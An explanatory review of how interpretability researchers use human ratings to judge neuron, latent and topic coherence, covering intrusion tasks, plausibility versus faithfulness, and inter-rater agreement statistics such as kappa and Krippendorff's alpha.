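# What human coherence ratings validate in interpretability research

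## What raters are shown and what their answers are meant to prove

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts little by little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a system learns but not what it learns. Interpretability research tries to work out what training produced. In its mechanistic branch, researchers pick a small piece of the network, find out what sort of input makes it react, and give the piece a description such as "dog heads" or "legal language".

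Researchers often check descriptions like these by asking people. They collect the images or sentences that made a part of the network react most strongly and ask whether these seem to belong together. A favourable answer shows that the examples seemed related to the people who looked at them. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can infer from it about the network.

### Units and the examples that stand for them

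*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any smaller part of a network that can have its own meaning and that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron. In convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, a unit is often a channel, which is a small filter that the network slides across the whole picture. A unit can also be a direction, meaning a fixed weighted mix of many neurons. Similarly, the sensor in a smoke alarm outputs a reading that rises when there is smoke, and in some models also during a long hot shower, so calling it a "smoke sensor" is a claim about why the reading is high.

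To guess at a unit's meaning, researchers usually run a large dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every item and keep the few items with the highest values, called the top-activating examples. This is like leaving a sound recorder in an unknown street for a year and playing back only the nine loudest recordings. If all nine are trains, there is probably a railway nearby, but the listener still doesn't know what the street usually sounds like.

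A feature visualization is an artificial image used as an alternative to real examples. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Without further constraints, this tends to produce a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. So researchers penalize fine-grained noise, jitter or rotate the image between steps, or restrict the search to images that resemble real photographs. The last option gives the most photographic pictures, but it may then be unclear what came from the network and what from the constraint. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) remark that researchers refined the process to produce the best-looking visualizations. This is a problem if the next step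 is to ask people whether the pictures look meaningful.

Single neurons are often a poor unit of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this problem. An SAE is a second, small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding together a few components from a large set.

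*Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on text search, gives the standard form. The layer's activations are a list h of d numbers. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the rebuilding error, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets the price of using more of them. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is a unit like any other: it has an activation and top-activating examples. Nothing in the formula refers to people. A latent survives training because it helps to rebuild h cheaply, and whether it also makes sense to a human reader is something researchers have to find out separately.

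Other researchers do the opposite and group neurons together. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used an algorithm to divide networks into groups of neurons, in the hope that the groups would be meaningful parts. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They link two neurons strongly either if the weight between them is large or if their activations rise and fall together. The algorithm then looks for neuron clusters, which are groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. This is like sorting a company's staff into teams by counting who emails whom, without reading the emails.

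Hod and colleagues call a cluster of neurons important if the network performs worse without it, and coherent if its neurons tend to respond to the same features of the input. They compute coherence as a statistic, whereas a coherence rating is a person's judgment that a set of examples shares a recognizable theme.

### A rating study from start to finish

A team testing whether the units of an image classifier are meaningful first has to choose which units to test. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit at random from that layer, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers and sampling uniformly from all units would favour those layers. The team then runs a dataset through the network, such as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. For each chosen unit, it sorts the photographs by how strongly they activate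 the unit and arranges the top nine in a grid.

The grids go to an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments. Most of these workers are lay raters, with no training in machine learning. What they have to answer varies more than one might expect. In one version the rater sees only the examples and scores how well they hang together. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for this, with 5 for a clear unifying theme and 1 for unrelated activations. (Language models did the judging there, but a person could use the same scale.)

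In another version, the rater also sees a proposed description. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) showed workers a neuron's top ten images and asked how much they agreed that a description fitted most of them, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Workers earned eight cents per response. The paper admits it is unclear which highly activating images to display, or how, and that these choices may affect the results.

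Careful teams also guard against inattentive workers. Zimmermann and colleagues made participants pass practice trials, included a few trials with obvious answers, excluded anyone who answered unreasonably fast, and let nobody take part twice.

Researchers then average the ratings, commonly from three raters per neuron, as in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). If the raters give a grid 5, 5 and 4, the unit scores 4.67, and the mean over all chosen units becomes the score of the layer or the network. The mean can hide disagreement between raters. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67, and so do scores of 4, 4 and 3, although the raters disagree much more in the first case. For yes-or-no answers, researchers commonly take either the average or the majority vote, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

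What does the final number measure? For studies that include a description, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an exact answer. The score is the share of highly activating inputs that fit the description:

recall = (inputs that activate the unit strongly and fit the description) / (inputs that activate the unit strongly)

Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to illustrate the problem: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their imaginary unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet", which scores 3 out of 3, while "dog" scores 2. But "animal" also scores 3, although the unit is inactive on half of the animals. Raters can't notice this because they never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. A coherence rating without a description is an even looser test, because the rater makes no claim that a picture of a bear could contradict.

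### Convincing people and describing the network

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrives at its output. An interpretation can have one without the other. For example, suppose a model has an extra component, trained on explanations written by people, that writes a sentence explaining each decision. The sentences will sound like good human reasons, but they may have nothing to do with how the model decided.

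Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give this judge.

Their rule for testing faithfulness is that human judgment of an interpretation's quality should play no part in it. To check an interpretation against the workings of a model, a person would have to know those workings already, and would then not need the interpretation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct interpretations to test against. People can compare an interpretation with what seems sensible to them, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

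An explanation can also be useful, they argue, without being true to how the model reached its answer. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect which words the model relied on.

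Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point to the opposite error. Some models work in ways that people don't, for instance by relying on textures or on pixel patterns too faint for people to see. A faithful explanation of such a model will look odd, and a measure of plausibility will give it a low score. A low coherence rating can therefore mean either that the unit responds to a jumble or that it responds to something regular for which the raters have no word. Barez and colleagues allow for the second possibility by defining a concept so that it need not have a natural human description.

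Jacovi and Goldberg's argument needs some adjustment before it applies to rating studies, because it concerns explanations of a model's decisions. The nine photographs in a grid record which inputs produced the highest activations, so only the theme a rater sees in them, or the name someone gives it, can be unfaithful.

Others think interpretability has to be measured with people. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude this because they see interpretability as "a human-centric model attribute." *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reaches a similar view on philosophical grounds. It is impossible to state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so the paper takes the pragmatic approach of measuring what people judge to be interpretable. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer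 vision models* (2019) grants that measures without people are cheaper and less subjective, but argues that they do not directly capture the quantity of interest, which is how interpretable an explanation is for a human observer.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg concede that faithfulness is not enough. In their example, the first stage of a system selects words from a text, and the second stage decides from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard. But the first stage could decide the answer itself and signal it to the second by selecting words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other. A reader would mistake those words for evidence. What people expect from an explanation therefore has to match what the model does, and the name of a unit also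 raises expectations.

Much of this dispute depends on whether there is a right answer to check people's responses against. A coherence rating has none, so the raters' responses become the score. In a prediction task, people guess which of two new inputs activates a unit more, and the network's activations determine whether they are right. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule is a reason not to treat ratings as evidence of faithfulness. It is much less clear that the rule counts against prediction tasks, and Zimmermann and colleagues chose a prediction task although they insist on human measurement.

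More recent work tends to treat the qualities as separate and ask for all of them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary, and Barez and colleagues score human interpretability separately from causal validity, meaning whether a component is responsible for a behaviour. Some papers still mix up the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) had workers rate how well a concept matched the five texts that most activated a neuron and named the task "Activation Faithfulness", although such a match falls well short of faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

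### Five claims about one dog unit

Consider a unit in an image classifier whose nine top-activating examples are all photographs of dogs. "This unit detects dogs" sounds like one statement, but people who make it may be claiming any of the following:

1. **Common theme.** People who look at the nine photographs see something that they share.
2. **Shared name.** People who have not conferred give the theme the same name, "dogs".
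3. **Prediction of activation.** On new photographs, the activation is high when there is a dog and low when there is none.
4. **Effect of changing the input.** Putting a dog into a picture raises the activation, and taking it out lowers it.
5. **Effect on the network's output.** The output depends on the unit as the name implies, so that the classifier gets worse at recognizing dogs when somebody switches the unit off.

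Each claim is stronger than the one before. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of a few neurons in the classifier that *Zoom In* describes, makes similar distinctions. According to the paper, it is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the stimulus is reliably a curve. It is more contentious to say that curves cause the firing, rather than something that accompanies them, or that the neuron has no second function.

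A coherence rating addresses the first claim. A rating of a proposed description only partly addresses the second, because it is easier for raters to accept the word "dogs" from a researcher than to come up with it themselves.

The first claim can hold without the second. Three raters might all give the grid a 5 while one has "dogs" in mind, another "pets" and the third "golden retrievers". Their ratings don't record this difference, even though only the rater thinking of "pets" would expect a photograph of a cat to belong in the grid.

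Even if every rater writes "dogs", the unit may respond to fur. A teddy bear would then activate it and a hairless dog would not, so the name would wrongly predict its response to some new photographs. *Feature Visualization* discusses a similar case, a neuron whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated a more varied set of images, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. One of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

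A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the dogs in a dataset nearly always stand on grass, and few other photographs contain any. A unit that responds to grass will then look like an excellent dog detector on every new photograph from the same source. The mistake shows only when the picture is changed, for example by replacing the dog with grass and finding that the activation stays the same. *Curve Detectors* reports a milder real case, in which many of the images that most strongly activated a curve neuron were clocks, so a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a clock detector. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes the test for this kind of mistake as covering part of an image, "say, a dog's head", and seeing whether the activation changes.

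Olah and colleagues would object that a feature visualization already partly supports the fourth claim. Everything in the optimized picture is there because it raised the unit's activation, which establishes a causal link. They consider such a picture, together with dataset examples, "already quite a strong argument" that one of their units detects dog heads. The causal link is an advantage over photographs alone, but the optimization shows only that this particular picture drives the unit. A person still has to decide that the relevant thing in the picture is a dog, and the obvious reading was wrong for the neuron that responded to fur.

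Finally, a unit that responds to dogs, and because of the dogs, may not affect the network's output, or may affect it in a way its name doesn't suggest. Later parts of the network may give its activation no weight. Other units may carry the same information, so that switching this one off changes nothing. Or the network may use the unit for something else, such as recognizing tennis balls. The photographs of dogs look the same in all three cases, so testing the fifth claim requires an intervention on the network, such as ablation, which means switching the unit off and watching the output. Barez and colleagues require an intervention in their textbook example, where a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it also shifts the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue.

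## Studies that ask people whether examples look meaningful

People judged the coherence of word groups from topic models well before anyone showed them a neuron's top-activating examples. Topic models are statistical methods for summarizing a large collection of documents. They describe each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words with a probability for each. If "museum", "gallery" and "painting" are among the most probable words, a reader will call the topic "art". The model doesn't name its topics, and, as with the latents of an SAE, the fitting procedure doesn't require them to make sense to anyone.

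### The odd word out

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues observed in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) that papers on topic models used to print a few example topics or simply assert that the topics were meaningful. They invented the intrusion task to measure this instead. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one was "out of place or does not belong with the others."

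Most people who see *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong. With *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, no word stands out, so they guess. The topic's score is the share of people who pick the intruder. This is better than asking whether the words belong together, because raters can't raise the score just by being agreeable.

Each job contained ten such tasks, and eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed each one for 7 to 15 cents. A topic about painting scored well. Another topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own five words.

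Researchers at the time usually compared topic models by measuring how well the models predicted documents they had not been fitted to. Chang and colleagues fitted three types of model to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. The type that generally predicted best did worst in the tests with people, and across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower intrusion scores. They suspected that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. They also mentioned that the test itself might explain part of the result, because the best-predicting type of model allows topics to be related to one another, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot.

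These models are old now, but the finding changed how researchers evaluated topics. They stopped relying on prediction and looked for a formula that would imitate human judgments more cheaply. The standard one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), scores a pair of words a and b as

NPMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

where P(a) is the probability of finding the word a in a short stretch of text from some reference collection, and P(a, b) is the probability of finding both words there. The score is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance would have it, and approaches 1 if they always do. A topic scores highly when its top words keep each other company in, say, Wikipedia.

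By 2021, researchers had mostly replaced human raters with the formula. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers on topic models built with neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none had run a systematic human evaluation. Hoyle and colleagues ran one on one classical and two neural models, with at least fifteen paid online workers per topic. They calculated that eight workers, as in the 2009 study, were too few to detect differences reliably. Some workers rated a topic's ten top words on a three-point scale. Others saw six words and were told to "Select which term is the least related to all other terms".

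One of the neural models scored much higher than the other models on NPMI. People saw much smaller differences, and although that model did better on the intrusion task, the classical model did better on ratings. Even with the best automated score, about a fifth of the significant differences between models corresponded to no real difference in the human scores.

People can rate a topic highly even when few can find its intruder, and the reverse also happens. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "condolences", "mourns", "esteemed" and "board_of_directors". Workers gave it an average rating of 2.60 out of 3, but only 23% found the intruder, when guessing among six words would give 17%. Another topic contained "inc", "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". It got a poor rating of 1.60, but 77% found the intruder, presumably because people can see which word isn't one of the abbreviations without knowing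 what they mean.

The first of these topics comes from death notices. A third, with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", comes from property listings, and again only 23% found the intruder. Both topics make sense to anyone who knows the newspaper. Chang and colleagues had the same problem in early trials, and removed all proper nouns because the task required too much general knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues asked the workers whether they knew the words. Workers said they did over 90% of the time for two of the models, but only 70% of the time for the neural model that NPMI favoured. That model's human scores rose when the researchers dropped the answers of people who didn't know the words, so a low score can reflect gaps in the raters' knowledge.

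*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters who know the subject agree better with automated coherence scores, using 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and ten philosophy students. Five of the students did an intrusion task with four topic words and one intruder. They identified the intruder least often for Top2Vec (69%), the topic model with the best automated score, and most often for BERTopic (90%), which had the second-worst.

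The other five students saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or from a mixture of two similar ones. Top2Vec ranked first on this task, so its topics were the easiest to tell apart even though they were the hardest to interpret individually. The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact ranking is not very reliable, but "coherent" evidently covers several properties that don't necessarily occur together.

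### Rating the examples

Studies of neural networks adopted these designs, the simplest of which is the rating. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used units to describe when an image classifier fails. For example, the classifier misses purses more often when a unit that seems to respond to buckles has a low activation. This helps engineers only if they can tell from the pictures that the unit responds to buckles, so the researchers tested whether people understood such pictures.

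The study's 1,200 visualizations each had three parts: the six top-activating photographs, the same photographs with a heatmap marking where the unit was active, and versions altered to increase the activation further. On Mechanical Turk, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers, nearly always five per visualization. They described what they saw, then rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were. For more than 800 of the features, the average answer to both questions was above 3 on the rating scale. When asked which part had helped most, workers chose the heatmaps alone 43% of the time, the altered photographs alone 18%, and both together 32%.

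The units came from a network trained to be robust against small malicious changes to its input. Singla and colleagues chose this kind of network because its feature visualizations are much easier to recognize, and they report that those of ordinary networks rarely mean anything to people. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks. The researchers also chose units that were statistically associated with the classifier's errors, rather than choosing them at random.

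More fundamentally, ease and confidence ratings describe the worker's state of mind. Someone can find a picture easy to understand and be wrong about it, and this part of the study had no way to mark an answer wrong. It supports only the first of the five claims, that people see a common theme, and the only evidence for that is their own report. In a separate study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each looked at two groups of failures and the units behind them. All of them could describe the units for at least one group, but four could not do so for both, in some cases because a unit seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires.

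Studies of text ask raters nearly the same question as studies of images. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), online participants saw three top-activating texts for each concept and rated from 1 to 5 whether the highlighted parts had "consistent semantic meanings". They also saw a summary of the concept, which makes the ratings hard to interpret, because people may well see a common meaning after reading the summary that they would not have seen from the texts alone.

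The simplest rating is a yes or a no. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns every word in a sentence into a long list of activations, and the list depends on the rest of the sentence. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) describes a method that puts words with similar lists together in clusters. (These are clusters of words, unlike the neuron clusters that Hod and colleagues studied.) Three annotators looked at 279 clusters, drawn at random from 1,000, along with the sentences in which the words occurred. They answered two questions:

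- "Is the cluster meaningful?"
- "Can the two clusters be combined to form a meaningful group?"

The second question was about neighbouring clusters, because the method builds larger clusters out of smaller ones. Annotators could also answer that they didn't know. The study covered only BERT's final layer because human labelling was so expensive.

Annotators can answer yes more easily than the question suggests. *ConceptX* (2022), a follow-up with nearly the same two questions, counts as meaningful any grouping by form, grammar or meaning, or any pattern specific to the task or the data. Past-tense verbs, capital cities and words that end in "-ing" all qualify. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what BERT has learned, since there is no reason to expect BERT to group words only by topic. But the more kinds of pattern annotators may accept, the more likely they are to find one in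 any twenty words, which makes a yes weaker evidence that the group is meaningful.

Later work relied less on human labeling. *ConceptX* added a step that automatically matches clusters with known linguistic categories, so people don't have to label those clusters again. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of the clusters in BERT's last layer match a single part of speech, such as nouns or verbs. The remaining clusters included mixtures like "Swedish" and "Sweden", which fail the automatic test even though a person would easily see what the words have in common.

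### Naming the theme

The second claim is that people give the theme the same name. To test it, researchers have to let people choose their own words, which few studies do. Singla and colleagues did so by having workers write one description of at most three words and another of at most fifteen before rating anything.

The paper prints five units that workers found easy to describe and five they found difficult, with a measure of how similar in meaning the workers' descriptions were. For one of the easy units, five workers wrote "plant", "colorful flowers", "leafy greens", "bunch of plants" and "plant". For another, they wrote "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". For the longer descriptions, the average similarity is 0.42 in both the easy and difficult groups. Ten examples are far too few to settle anything, but in these ten, workers' descriptions were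 on average no more alike for the easy units than for the difficult ones.

Studies far more often give people a name and ask whether it fits. *CLIP-Dissect* names neurons automatically, using a model trained on images and captions to choose the best match from 20,000 common English words. In its crowd study, three workers per neuron saw the ten top-activating images with the chosen word and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it matched. The study covered up to 200 random neurons in each of five layers of two image classifiers. The average was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". The first layers, where neurons often respond to plain colours, scored highest, at 3.83 and 3.90.

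The method's names scored 3.57, less than one point above the 2.61 average for names the study picked at random from the word list and gave to some neurons. You would expect a random English word under ten photographs to score close to 1. The paper attributes the higher score to noise in crowdsourced answers. Whatever the reason, the scale in practice started at about 2.6, so 3.57 is weaker approval than it looks on its own. Most rating studies don't include random names, so their readers can't know where the scale starts.

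Agreement was much higher in a small study by O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, which examined neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For each neuron, they collected the 100 top-activating images, used an algorithm to group the images that the network represents similarly, and computed a direction for each group. One neuron responded to both apples and sports pitches, and the method gave a direction for each.

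Eight participants, three of them experts, then saw four sets of images, each with a label, and said whether they agreed with the label. They agreed in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". This is good evidence that the labels were acceptable, but only two questions on the form addressed whether the participants would have come up with "curvy" by themselves.

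*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examines a well-known case in which people do agree on what to call a unit. It describes an earlier method in which raters interpreted the 60 images that activated a unit most. If they labeled 50 of the 60 "lamp", the unit scored 0.83. Any unit scoring above 0.75 counted as an object detector, and researchers had reported many of these.

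Gale and colleagues recorded activations in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They then compared several measures of how selectively a unit responds to one kind of object, including people's interpretations of the unit's feature visualizations. Even the most selective units were poor detectors. They failed to respond to many photographs of the object, responded to many photographs of other things, or both. In two newer networks, units that other researchers had described as object detectors had the same problem. This is less surprising given that ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per category, so fifty of the sixty photographs that activate a unit most could show lamps even if the unit barely responds to the other 1,250 photographs of lamps.

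So a shared name (the second claim) does not guarantee prediction of activation (the third). Gale and colleagues go further and conclude that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on a strict definition of "detector". They counted a response as correct only if the photograph belonged to the right category, so a response to a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it would count as a false alarm if the photograph's category was "desk". A unit that responds consistently to lampshades might also fail as a lamp detector. Their results do rule out the statement that such a unit responds only to lamps.

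### Finding the intruder in a network

The intrusion task avoids some of these problems because it has a right answer. O'Mahony and colleagues also used it. They asked eight participants four questions each, and in each question the participant had to find the one image that did not belong with four others. All 32 answers were correct.

A perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing where the intruders came from. They were images that strongly activated another direction, found from the same neuron or the same starting point. An algorithm had already separated the two groups because the network treated them as dissimilar. For example, one neuron in the paper responds to peacocks and vans, so a question built from it would show four vans and a peacock. This is a sensible test of whether the method separates the two themes, but it doesn't measure how precise either theme is.

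How much the choice of intruder matters is easy to work out. Suppose that a share s of the raters see which item is different, and the rest guess among all n items. The expected score is then

score = s + (1 − s)/n

This example compares a unit that responds only to terriers with one that responds to animals of any kind, using five pictures each time. The shares in the third column are invented for illustration.

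| Four activating pictures | Intruder | Raters who see the difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four terriers | Teapot | 100% | 100% |
| Four terriers | Spaniel | 25% | 40% |
| Horse, parrot, trout, beetle | Teapot | 100% | 100% |

An intrusion score measures how far the examples differ from the intruder as much as it measures how well they fit together. For example, the same terrier unit could score 100% when the intruder is a teapot and 40% when it is a spaniel. If one team tested the terrier unit with a spaniel and another tested a mixed-animal unit with a teapot, the vaguer unit would score sixty points higher.

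Prouteau and colleagues checked for this in their own data by measuring how similar in meaning each intruder was to the topic words. Students did worse when the intruder was more similar, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and correcting for it did not change the order of the models. Still, the intruders were not equally hard for all the models, and were probably easier to spot for BERTopic and Top2Vec than for one of their competitors. The effect could easily be larger in a study with few questions, or in one that compares methods which supply their own intruders.

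The formula also works backwards, which helps when comparing scores from tests with different numbers of items. If 23% of workers find the intruder among six words, and those who didn't see it were guessing, then only about 8% saw it. This estimate is rough because people don't always guess evenly. The workers who picked "taxis" scored below chance because they were not guessing.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the task to SAE latents in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Researchers usually evaluate a latent by having a language model write a one-sentence explanation, then testing whether the explanation predicts the latent's activations. Paulo and Belrose object that a bad result may be due to a poor explanation. They also see no reason why an interpretable latent's meaning must fit into a sentence. In their view, it is enough if a person can grasp the pattern intuitively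 and use it to tell activating texts from others.

In this test, a rater sees five short texts and no explanation of the latent. Each text is 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Four of the texts activate the latent. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't, although it activates some other latent. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the range of activation strengths, chosen at random, so the test also covers weaker activations, unlike studies that show only the strongest examples.

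Human accuracy averaged 65% on 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. With the strongest activations, accuracy was 78%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. By the formula above, 65% accuracy means the rater recognized the intruder without guessing in a little over half of the cases.

The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They had no way of knowing the right answers, but as SAE researchers they had seen many latents and knew what kinds of pattern to look for. Lay raters might do worse. The display also helped by highlighting the tokens that activated the latent in the activating texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. If the highlights fall on a verb in four texts and on "of" and half a surname in the fifth, a rater can pick out the fifth without understanding much about any of them.

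A variant of the test again shows that the choice of intruder affects the result, this time with real latents. All five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the latent's activation range. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, did best when four texts came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom tenth, and was still right only 51% of the time. When most of the texts came from the weaker end of the range, it did no better than chance.

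*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) classes intrusion tasks as a form of prediction, because a person has to tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. That seems to overstate what raters do with topic words, since a rater who picks "apple" has only noticed that the other five words are animals. It fits Paulo and Belrose's version better, where the rater in effect predicts which of five texts leaves the latent inactive, and the latent's activations decide whether the prediction is right. Their version tests only part of the third of the five claims, because the rater knows that exactly one text is inactive and can compare it with four that are not, whereas a name like "legal language" should also work for a single text on its own. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators made predictions from written explanations instead, and chose the activating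 text from a pair in 87% of cases.

Finding the intruder doesn't test the second claim, as Paulo and Belrose intended. Two raters can both find it, one because the other four texts are about court cases and one because they are all in the past tense. The raters would then disagree about whether a recipe written in the past tense belongs with those four.

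## How far raters agree and how the set-up sways them

Three people might each give a grid of photographs a 4 because they find it coherent, or because they would give almost any grid a 4. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers check whether people working separately rate the same grids as good and the same grids as bad.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when both raters nearly always say yes. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 grids, each call 90 of them coherent, and agree on 84. If each had picked 90 grids at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, with both saying yes to about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both saying no to about 1 (0.1 × 0.1).

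Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The kappa here is only 0.11 because the raters seldom rejected the same grids. Both accepted 82 grids and both rejected 2, but they split over the other 16. The first rater rejected ten grids, and the second rejected only two of those ten. Their ratings would be of little use to someone who wanted to know which units were incoherent. If each rater had instead called half of the grids coherent, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

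Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5. In the common quadratic version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Some papers also report within-one agreement, the share of cases in which two ratings differ by at most one point.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some items:

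α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all items. Alpha is 0 when ratings of the same item disagree as much, on average, as ratings drawn at random.

The intraclass correlation treats the question as one about variance, meaning how widely the ratings spread. In the version that matters here,

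ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the spread in ratings comes from real differences between the items, and the rest comes from differences in how strict the raters are and from noise.

### Two studies with opposite results

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a system that stores statistics about the parts of a network and uses a language model to answer questions about them, such as which parts respond to smiling. Nine evaluators, from beginners to experts, rated the system's answers on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. The scale and the statistics are the same as in a coherence study, though the evaluators judged written answers rather than grids of photographs.

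For a network that generates faces, the average rating was 4.01. Two evaluators came within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. Alpha averaged 0.021 and the intraclass correlation 0.066. By the usual benchmarks, which the paper quotes, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor and an alpha below 0.667 allows only tentative conclusions. Agreement was nearly the same in a second set of ratings, for an image classifier, with 75.9% within one point and an alpha of −0.009.

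Raters can come within one point of each other almost four times out of five without agreeing more than they would by chance. Suppose two evaluators ignored the answers and drew their ratings at random from a hypothetical mix of 35% 5s, 40% 4s, 20% 3s and 5% 2s. Their average would be 4.05, and they would match exactly 32.5% of the time and come within one point 78.5% of the time. The real figures for the face network were 32.1% and 78.4%. This doesn't mean the evaluators rated at random, but when most ratings are 4s and 5s, within-one agreement is not enough to rule that out.

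One of the seven qualities was faithfulness, with the question "Does the explanation accurately reflect the model's behavior?" Evaluators gave it 4.03 on average and were within a point of each other 75.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.008. They tended to rate the answers as faithful but did not agree on which ones were. This is roughly what one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, since a person can't compare an explanation with a computation they don't know. Chouman and colleagues present the ratings as a sanity check and base their stronger claims on interventions.

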